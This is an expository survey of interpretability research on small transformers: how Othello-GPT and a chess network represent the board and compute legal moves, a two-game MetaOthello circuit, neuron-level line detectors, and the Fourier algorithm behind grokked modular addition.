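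If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their board probe and the table of weights that produces the final scores to the residual stream after every layer. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This held even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler cue might be enough to find the legal moves, such as whether an empty square has opposing discs around it.

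The board still matters in these positions. Editing it after move 30 left an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to correct it in later layers. Either way, finding the board in the network does not show that all its legal moves come from a single computation on that board.

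### A chess network trained on human games

The evidence so far comes mostly from random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) reported that Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on the championship version of Othello-GPT, and suspected that the championship set was too small. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time in standard notation, in which "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. The notation usually omits the square a piece comes from. A 16-layer network produced legal moves 99.8% of the time, and an eight-layer network 99.6%. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games still matched a game in the training data.

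Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece on either side, which makes 13 possibilities. Like Nanda and colleagues, he labelled the sides "mine" and "yours" instead of using the colours. The best probe on the larger network was 99.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% on the same network with random weights. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller network and reached a similar level only at layer 12 of the larger one.

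For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. If the network uses the representation, it should then play as if the piece were gone. He sampled five of the network's moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on the board without the piece.

| Larger network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
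|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The 40.5% is low because the unedited network often moves the piece in question. The edit clearly works, but less cleanly than in Othello. In an example from Karvonen, removing one pawn also lowered the probe's confidence about the other pawns. Choosing a different edit strength for each position raised the 92% to about 98%, so some of the remaining errors come from the editing method, not the network. But later experiments cast doubt on whether chess networks use the board that a probe finds.

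The chess network also represents the players' skill, which is not part of the rules. A probe classified players as weak (an Elo rating below 1550) or strong (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. Karvonen computed a direction for strong play from the average activations in strong and weak games, and adding it to the network's activations made the network play better. The effect was largest in games that started with 20 random moves, where the network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A probe classified 99.4% of such games as weak play, so the network had apparently been predicting weak players' moves because the openings looked like theirs. Matching predictions to the players' skill reduces the training loss, since weak and strong players choose differently among the same legal moves.

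### Seven language models and "unsupervised grounding"

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not they had already been trained on ordinary text. Legal play is therefore not unique to Othello-GPT's design. With 2 million games, a tenth of Li and colleagues' training set, between 7.6% and 16.6% of predictions were illegal. Earlier training on text often made the results worse.

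Yuan and Søgaard also claim up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right positions on a board without ever having seen a board. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

Their measurements don't support this description. They look for a linear map from one model's final hidden activations to another's on the same games. In the supervised version, they fit the map using pairs of activations from the same position. In the unsupervised version, a separate network learns to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, and they adjust the map until the two are hard to tell apart. The reported score is the average cosine similarity after mapping, which measures how closely the two sets of vectors match in direction.

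This comparison does not use the board, so two models could score high because both represent the board, or because both represent the list of moves or the same rough habits of play. In the results table, the unsupervised scores range from 72.6% to 97.2%, and none reaches 99%. The models in that table had learned from only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves in 27% to 38% of random-game positions, so what they had in common was not the ability to play legally. The table includes no untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from training.

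Another of their tests is more relevant to the layout of the board. In the examples they show, the square whose embedding was most similar to that of the predicted move was next to that move on the board. Li and colleagues had similarly found that the directions of their probes formed a rough grid, but a jumbled version of the grid appeared even in an untrained network. The probes and edits of Nanda and colleagues remain much better evidence that a network represents the board.

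### From the board to the broken rule

A board is only a state, and the rules determine which states can follow it. Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations also show that a move has broken a rule, and which rule it broke. They divide illegal moves into three kinds. The examples are from the sample game after Black opens at C4, with White to play.

| Rule broken | Example | Why it is illegal |
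|---|---|---|
| Occupied square | C4 | Black's disc is already there |
| No flanking | D3 | No line of black discs ends in a white one |
| Wrong turn | F5 | Black could trap the white disc on E5 from here, but White traps nothing |

A move on the wrong turn also fails to flank, so it is really a special case of the second kind.

The researchers took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one and recorded the residual stream after layer 5 at that move. A linear probe could tell legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which chose between "legal" and the three kinds of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is odd because that violation is the easiest to find in the input. Nobody can play on the four centre squares, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier move in the list.

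It is less clear what these probes found. Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves, so nothing in training rewarded learning to label them. A sequence with an illegal move is also unlike anything in that data, so the probes may be detecting unusual activations rather than a representation of the move as illegal.

Another of Cao and colleagues' tests shows more directly that the network's representation of the board follows the flipping rule from one move to the next. In 1,000 positions where a legal move flips exactly one disc, they compared that move with another legal move that leaves the same disc alone. The board probe's score for "mine" against "yours" on that disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, which is a very large gap.

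They also tried to detect illegal moves without any labelled examples. If $z_t$ is the residual stream at move $t$, the length of the step from the previous move is

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The detector compares each step with the usual length for that point in legal games. Steps at illegal moves tend to be shorter. The detector averages this shortfall over the suspect move and the next three, then subtracts the average over the four moves before. Its AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher score than a random legal one, was about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It did best on moves that don't flank (0.76) and worse on occupied squares (0.60).

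The score rose to about 0.75 when they measured the steps with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i,$$

where training sets the directions $v_i$ and the offset $b$, and keeps most of the coefficients $f_i$ at zero. The hope is that each direction then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a particular disc, even though the original activations mix many things together. Cao and colleagues' dictionaries had 8,192 directions for vectors of 512 numbers, with roughly 220 in use at a time. They measured the step between the lists of coefficients instead of between the vectors. Of the eight kinds of autoencoder they tried, several did better than the plain residual stream, and 0.75 is the score of the best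 one.

Even so, this is a weak detector. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the plain residual stream, it catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. About 0.2% of Othello-GPT's moves are illegal, so even if the detector worked equally well on the network's own mistakes, fewer than one in 200 of the moves it flagged would be illegal.

It is also unclear why illegal steps are shorter. It may be because a move that flanks nothing also flips nothing, so the network has less to update. In that case the detector would respond to the number of flips rather than to the broken rule. Cao and colleagues present their result as a correlation and leave it to future work to test whether pushing the activations in the direction of a violation would make the network play an illegal move. Other researchers have found individual neurons that detect flanking, which comes closer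 to showing that the network applies the rule.

### One network with two sets of rules

Each network described so far learned only one game, which makes it hard to separate what it learned about the rules from what it learned about the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on equal mixtures of two games, without labels in the input showing which game each sequence came from. They varied the rule for which moves are legal separately from the rule for how a move changes the board.

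| Game | Legal moves | What happens to a trapped line |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must trap opposing discs | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | Must trap opposing discs | Only the discs at the two ends flip |
| DelFlank | Next to one of the player's own discs | The discs disappear |
| Iago | As in Classic, with the names of the squares scrambled | All of them flip |

The mixed networks learned both of their games almost as well as networks trained on only one. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, they all scored at least 0.98 on each game.

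The network shares a representation of the board between the two games. Chawla and colleagues fitted one set of board probes to Classic positions and another to positions from the second game. Adding a direction from the Classic probe changed the predictions in the other game almost as effectively as adding one from that game's own probe. For Iago, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after a rotation that lined them up. The same procedure on random directions gave 0.68. A single rotation of the activations, at any layer except the last, also turned the network's predictions for a Classic game into nearly perfect predictions for the same game in Iago's scrambled square names. Renaming the squares therefore rotates the representation but hardly changes its structure.

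The main information the network keeps separate is which game it is playing. The same opening sequence is often legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produces a different board in each. The best prediction then weights the legal moves on each board by how likely that game is. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit made up of the layer 4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5 and the layer 5 MLP. The layer 4 MLP is active mainly along the directions that represent squares where the two games differ.

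They tested the circuit on sequences that fit both games, looking only at moves legal in exactly one of them. Without intervention, the moves legal only in Classic got 48% of the probability on these moves. Pushing the circuit towards Classic raised this to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to another attention head in layer 5 had no effect. Ablating the circuit raised the probability on moves valid only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The total probability on valid moves was still 96.4%, down from 99.9%, so someone who measured only that could easily have missed what the circuit does.

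Classic and NoMidFlip have the same rule about which moves are legal, so the network's predictions for them can differ only because their boards do. Yet pushing the activations at layer 5 towards NoMidFlip changed the predicted moves while hardly changing how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network keeps track of both boards and changes how much weight it gives each one. The circuit therefore selects between sets of rules and does not itself contain the rule for trapping discs.

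On long sequences of moves that fit both games, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Such sequences are almost certainly Classic, because a random DelFlank game soon makes a move that Classic forbids. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be possible Classic games after five moves, about 19 after ten, and no more than one after twelve. Tracking the DelFlank board therefore helps the network little. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the accuracy for that board to 77% and made DelFlank moves more probable. The same push at layer 5 had almost no effect on the moves, because the network had already selected one game by then. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, on one size of network, so we don't yet know how a network would divide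 its weights among many sets of rules, or treat a set that was rare in its training data.

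## How Othello legality is computed, neuron by neuron

After Othello-GPT computes which discs are "mine" and "yours", it uses that board to compute which squares are legal moves. Researchers have traced much of this second step to individual neurons, many of which check only a few squares. Together, these neurons look more like a long list of cases than like the game's written rule.

### One rule or 960 cases

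For a square $s$ and a step $d$ in one of the eight directions, write $s+nd$ for the square $n$ steps away. The rule is then

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \exists d\,\exists n\ge 1:\ \text{yours}(s+d)\wedge\dots\wedge\text{yours}(s+nd)\wedge\text{mine}(s+(n+1)d).$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\exists$ means "there is", and a line that leaves the board doesn't count. A program can apply this formula to every square and direction with the same few lines of code.

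One can also write the rule as a list in which each entry names particular squares. For example, the entry that lets White play C3 in the sample game requires C3 to be empty, D4 to be "yours" and E5 to be "mine".

The length of the list depends on the geometry of the board. A square with $k$ squares between it and the edge in some direction has $k-1$ possible lines in that direction (none if $k$ is 0 or 1), because a line needs at least one opposing disc followed by one of the player's own. A corner has seven squares in each of three directions, so it has 3 × 6 = 18 lines.

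| Squares | Number of squares | Lines for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Rest of the edge | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring, around the centre | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| All playable squares | 60 | | 960 |

The list and the formula agree in every position on an ordinary board. The formula also works unchanged on a ten-by-ten board, but the list has no entries for the new squares. A mistake in the formula causes errors all over the board, while one entry of the list can be wrong or missing without affecting the other 959.

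A neuron is well suited to checking one entry. Suppose that $e$, $y$ and $m$ are each 1 if C3 is empty, D4 is "yours" and E5 is "mine", and 0 if not. A neuron with the activation

$$\max(0,\; e + y + m - 2)$$

is active only if all three are true, and its output weights can then raise the score for C3. But it can't check the same shape elsewhere on the board. Othello-GPT keeps the whole board in a single vector, and each layer's neurons process that vector only once, so it has no equivalent of a program's loop over squares.

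### Working out the board from rules of thumb

Othello-GPT does the easiest part of the rule, finding the empty squares, almost entirely in layer 0, the first of its eight layers. Attention heads there pass on which squares earlier moves have filled. The research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports that the latest move's own embedding marks the square just played. Nanda and colleagues compared what these heads write for each move with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square. For the best-matching head, the cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, so the heads write something close to "not empty". A head applies the same weights to every move it attends to, so this part of the rule is fairly close to a single computation for the whole board.

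Working out who owns each disc is harder. The best-known account comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the network combines many rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. The main example is neuron 421 in layer 1, whose rule is:

*If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

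The four squares form a straight line inwards from the edge. D4 is one of the centre squares, so it is always occupied and the neuron doesn't need to check it. Discs that have just flipped are always "yours" from the perspective of the player who moves next.

A linked case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces the rule back to the input. One neuron in layer 0 is active when A4 has just been played, and it helps activate neuron 421. Another, neuron 377, suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is empty. Three attention heads detect whether B4 is among the earlier moves and, if it is, switch neuron 377 off. The study does not explain how the network checks C4.

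The rule is often wrong, because a move on A4 can also flip discs along the edge or a diagonal and leave this line alone. In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours" after the move on A4. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly stayed off. In the other seven, both were occupied but at least one still belonged to the player to move. Neuron 421 switched on anyway and pushed the board representation the wrong way, but later layers corrected the mistake by layer 4. In the position where the researchers first noticed this circuit, it gave the right answer but accounted for only 20–25% of the change in how the network represented C4.

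A network that represents the board almost perfectly would surprisingly be using an unreliable rule to compute it. A comment below Lin and colleagues' post offers a good explanation. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, and an ordinary program looks that up on the board after the previous move. Othello-GPT finishes that earlier board only in its middle layers, and attention in layer 1 can read only what the earlier move's vector contained at the same depth. The early layers therefore have to use guesses, which later layers can improve.

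### Neurons that recognise lines

Some neurons in the later layers match entries in the list of legal moves. Lin and colleagues compared each neuron's activity with the lines present on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons that each detect one or more lines for a single square with an F1 score above 0.99. A neuron scores 1 only if it is active whenever one of its lines is present and never otherwise.

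They then counted how many of the possible lines have a detector. Their total of 1,036 includes 76 lines for the four centre squares, where no move is ever possible. Detectors for a single move in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the total at an F1 score above 0.99. Allowing any neuron with a score above 0.9 raises this to 90.6%. If none of the 76 unusable lines counted as covered, these figures would correspond to about 81% and 98% of the 960 real lines, and the network's set of detectors would be close to complete.

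Lin and colleagues also ablated the detectors, or switched them off, to test whether they raise the probability of the corresponding moves. Ablating a detector in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and raised that of the other moves by 0.03%. This is the expected direction, but the effect is small, which suggests that several neurons do the same job. Othello-GPT's training makes this likely because it used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

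In layer 7, ablating detectors had the opposite effect, raising the probability of their moves by an average of 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to spread the probability evenly over the legal moves. This would make sense if the effects of the earlier detectors add up. A move that traps discs along three lines would then have its probability raised three times, but it should end up no more probable than a move that traps discs along one.

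The evidence supports a board stage and a move stage that overlap. When Lin and colleagues applied a board probe after every layer, the representation of individual squares fluctuated in layers 0 to 4 and mostly settled around layer 5. They found no significant number of line detectors in layers 0 to 2. Singh and colleagues found evidence that the later layers depend on one copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% before the removal to 33%, no better than picking one of the three states at random.

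However, legal moves gradually become more probable from the earliest layers onwards, and illegal squares next to a disc score higher than other illegal squares. The network may therefore also be using the cruder rule that a legal square must touch an occupied one. Lin and colleagues also found "clock" neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have passed. These may help because some squares, such as corners, can't be legal in the first few moves and are rarely legal early in a random game. The rules of Othello don't state this condition, but it follows from them.

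### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that matched lines they had already written down, whereas Singh and colleagues used a program to propose a description for every neuron.

1. For each position in 6,000 games, an ordinary Othello program computes 320 yes-or-no facts. There are 192 about whether each square is "mine", "yours" or empty, 64 about which square was just played and 64 about which discs have just flipped.
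2. For each neuron, a standard algorithm fits a decision tree that predicts the activation from these facts. The tree asks at most four questions in a row, such as "is D4 yours?", and each answer determines the next question. At the end of each path is a predicted activation.
3. A threshold divides the ends of the paths into "on" and "off".
4. Every path to an "on" end becomes a list of conditions joined by "and". The program tidies these up, so that "not yours and not empty" becomes "mine".
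5. Joining the paths with "or" gives a complete description of when the neuron should be active.

The result has the form of this invented example: "(C3 is empty and D4 is yours and E5 is mine) or (C3 is empty and C4 is yours and C5 is mine)". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, and the list of 960 lines has the same form. Given a line, the program can also find the neurons whose descriptions that line satisfies.

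The researchers measured each tree by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) scored above 0.7. Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons that the trees described well. The trees also did better than linear formulas with few terms, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of discs rather than adding up separate contributions.

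Singh and colleagues then replaced the activation of every neuron that scored above 0.7 with its tree's prediction, in whole groups of layers but not in layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, accuracy fell sharply, most in layers 5 and 6.

This is good evidence that the trees capture what matters about these neurons, but it does not turn Othello-GPT into a set of written rules, because the other neurons and all the attention heads still run as before. The trees also get the true board from an outside program. This makes little difference in the later layers, since the network represents the board nearly perfectly by then, and trees that used the network's own board representation fitted about equally well. In the early layers, the substituted trees may supply information about the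 board that the network has not yet worked out.

### Switching off one line at a time

Singh and colleagues also ran a more specific test of whether the neurons for one line affect only that line. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines of three squares that would make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one of the two at random and switched off every neuron whose tree responded to it. Then they compared positions where only that line was present with control positions where only the other one was. If the neurons affect only their own line, the move's probability should fall in the first set of positions and hardly change in the controls.

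| Effect on the move's probability | Line whose neurons are off, all 60 squares | Other line, all 60 squares | Line whose neurons are off, 48 outer squares | Other line, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Lost more than 90% | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Lost more than 95% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Lost more than 99% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

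The neurons clearly matter more for their own line. Over all 60 squares, the average drop is less than twice as large as in the controls, and there are three to four times as many near-total losses. The paper's abstract describes the effect as roughly five to ten times as strong as in the controls, but the ratio reaches ten only for the most extreme losses on the 48 outer squares. The neurons seem less specialised near the centre.

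After the researchers switched off a line's neurons, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in 71% of positions and at least a hundredth in 94%. The network's set of most probable moves was still entirely legal in 99.4%. That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because illegal moves have almost no probability to begin with. In one example, the logit for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, which makes the move about ninety times less probable relative to a move whose logit doesn't change. But D1 still ranked above all the illegal squares, whose logits were only 2.19.

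Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. Some of the remaining probability may have a simpler cause. They selected positions where the control line did not make the move legal, but they did not rule out other lines. If a third line also made the move legal, the network was right to keep predicting it.

### What the other neurons may be doing

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good description of this kind, and a tree with an $R^2$ of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. One reason may be that the trees are limited to four questions, while a line with $n$ opposing discs has $n+2$ conditions to check: the square is empty, each of the $n$ discs is "yours", and the last disc is "mine".

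| Opposing discs in the line | Conditions | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 304 |
| 2 | 4 | 228 |
| 3 | 5 | 180 |
| 4 | 6 | 132 |
| 5 | 7 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 36 |

A path with four questions can fully specify only the 532 lines in the first two rows. The other 428 lines need at least five questions. A neuron that perfectly detects one of these longer lines could therefore get a poor description. A neuron that detects both a short and a long line could also get a good score even if its tree leaves out the long one.

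The 320 facts also leave out the move number, so clock neurons may look complicated even though they are easy to describe. Other neurons may respond by degrees rather than switching on and off, or may make sense only as part of a group. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) addresses the last possibility by building its Othello-GPT circuits from directions in a learned dictionary instead of neurons. It finds several readable circuits but presents only representative cases with a clean structure, so it doesn't estimate how much of the network could be explained this way.

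Part of the remainder must also keep track of flips. Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) studies circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Singh and colleagues call these mechanisms "explicitly *not* rule-based", which seems too strong, because Maar analyses flips with rules. Each rule is true if a certain number of "mine" discs must flip in a given direction before the line reaches a particular "yours" disc. Maar then compares a neuron's average activation when a rule is true and when it is false. The nonlinear function in Othello-GPT's neurons never goes below about −0.17, so if the average is more than 0.17 higher when the rule is true, the neuron's average activation in those cases must be positive.

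Maar's flip rules describe the same lines as the legality rule, seen from the other player's side. A programmer would normally write one function that follows a line and use it both to find legal moves and to flip discs. At least in this respect, Othello-GPT has learned the same part of the rules twice, using different neurons at different depths, such as neuron 421 in layer 1 for flips and the detectors in layers 4 to 6 for legal moves.

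### Is the list the rule?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT has learned only a bag of independent heuristics, although they can't rule out that it also contains a short general algorithm. Another commenter on their post questions whether the two are alternatives. If someone wrote a program for legal Othello moves with a few nested loops and ran all its checks at once on parallel hardware, an observer would see only many small local checks, much like the neurons in Othello-GPT. The commenter borrows a criterion from circuit theory, where a family of circuits counts as implementing an algorithm if a short program can generate all of them. By analogy, a list of cases would express a general rule if it had a short description.

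The list of 960 lines easily meets this standard, because the formula at the start generates it. It is much less clear that Othello-GPT's actual neurons do, because a short description of the ideal list would leave out their irregularities. The neurons overlap, some respond to the number of moves played, and others produce errors that later layers have to correct. Lin and colleagues also report that neuron 421's rule does not carry over to the corresponding squares elsewhere on the board.

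A researcher could look for a common template directly in the weights. The neuron for C3, D4 and E5 needs input weights that point along "C3 empty", "D4 yours" and "E5 mine". The neuron for the same shape one column to the right needs "D3 empty", "E4 yours" and "F5 mine". If the network had a common template, one fixed transformation of the vectors would turn the first set of weights into the second, and would do the same for other pairs of neurons one column apart. Rotations would connect the eight directions in the same way. The researcher could estimate such a transformation from some pairs and test it on the rest.

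The network's representation of the board has some of the structure this would need. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, about 60% of the squares whose vectors are closest to a given square's are its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares predicts 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24% when the same probe learns from random codes for real boards. But the paper does not study how this structure relates to how the network computes moves, and squares could have similar vectors even if the neurons that read them had nothing in common.

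Even if the template fit perfectly, the network would still have separate copies of it. Singh and colleagues could weaken one line for a square while affecting another much less, which would be impossible if both depended on the same neurons. The copies all read the same board, which labels discs "mine" and "yours". This halves the list to 960 entries, from the 1,920 it would need if discs were labelled black and white. Othello-GPT has thus generalised across players, and largely across squares when it checks whether they are empty, but the evidence so far suggests that it handles most of the lines separately.

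The network has plenty of room to do so, since layers 5 and 6 alone have 4,096 neurons for 960 lines. Several commenters on Lin and colleagues' post suspect that the network's size or design is the reason. One suggests training a narrower network on less data to see whether it finds a more compact solution. Another asks about a network that receives the board as an image, with a separate vector for each square. That network would, by design, use the same neurons to process every square.

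If the network learns each line separately, it should handle rare lines worse than common ones. Training would adjust the detector for a line with six opposing discs only when such a line came up. A network with one general computation would also improve on long lines through training on short ones. The chess network that needed separate examples to learn to block checks had this kind of weakness.

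The usual error rate, an illegal top move in only 0.01% of positions, can't show whether Othello-GPT lacks a detector for some line. Without that detector, the model would give too little probability to a legal move, but its most probable move would normally still be another legal one. Singh and colleagues' ablations can't show this either, because they used only the shortest lines.

Cao and colleagues report that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Their appendix describes the curve as cumulative, so it would rise even if the risk were the same on every move. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the network has trouble with the longer lines that a fuller board allows. A better test would take moves that are legal because of exactly one line, group them by the length of that line, and check whether the network gives them as much probability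 as the other legal moves.

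## Modular addition and Sudoku: algorithms found in the weights

Othello-GPT checks most lines with separate neurons. Researchers have found that two other small networks, one trained on modular addition and one on Sudoku, use computations that follow the structure of their problems more closely.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

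In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, followed by an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. It gives the number $a$ the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, with $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle. The calculation has four steps.

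1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at a few frequencies.
2. Attention and the neurons combine them into the sine and cosine of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

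4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Since 113 is prime, $w(a+b-c)$ is a whole number of turns only if $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, that is, only if $c$ is the right answer.

For example, on a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the network starts with the coordinates of both hours. Ten o'clock is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and three o'clock is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°, or 1 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, the answer 2 scores 0.866, and the answer 7, opposite 1 on the clock, scores −1.

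The right answer scores only 0.134 higher than its neighbour here, and with a modulus of 113 the gap would be less than 0.002. Adding more frequencies solves this problem. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where the right answer is 2.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
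| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All the waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses only five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Evidence from the weights

These waves appear in the weights of the embedding, which has sizeable components at only six frequencies. The rest of the network uses five of them. The weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores are almost entirely combinations of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation.

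Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation.

| What stays in the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the components of the scores at the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten directions from neurons to scores | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the five frequencies slightly improved the network's performance, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise.

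This is a more complete account than anyone has for Othello-GPT. Replacing the activations of the 433 specialised neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged, although the other 79 neurons still ran as before. The computation is also more general than Othello-GPT's line detectors, because the same five pairs of waves handle all 12,769 possible sums. Damage to one pair would therefore affect sums of every kind.

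### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Since Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is computed with only the five final frequencies kept in the scores, and it falls once these frequencies are enough to answer correctly. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it rises once the network depends on them even for pairs it could have memorised.

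| Phase | Passes | Loss on training and test pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore learns the general algorithm during thousands of passes in which its test loss hardly changes. The test loss drops only when the network discards what it has memorised.

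The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Once the training loss is close to zero, little else changes the weights. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than computing them all with one algorithm, so weight decay favours the algorithm. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers used this idea of competing circuits to predict, and then confirm, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

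In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network, without attention, to add modulo 23. Its waves were already growing while it memorised, mixed with components at other frequencies that fitted the training pairs. Weight decay then removed the extra components. In this network, memorising looks more like a distorted version of the general algorithm than a separate circuit. The total size of the weights also kept growing when the network started to generalise, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it was already falling.

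A network can learn a rule without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained on enough pairs, training and test loss fell together. Their measures can't predict when a network will grok, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up with.

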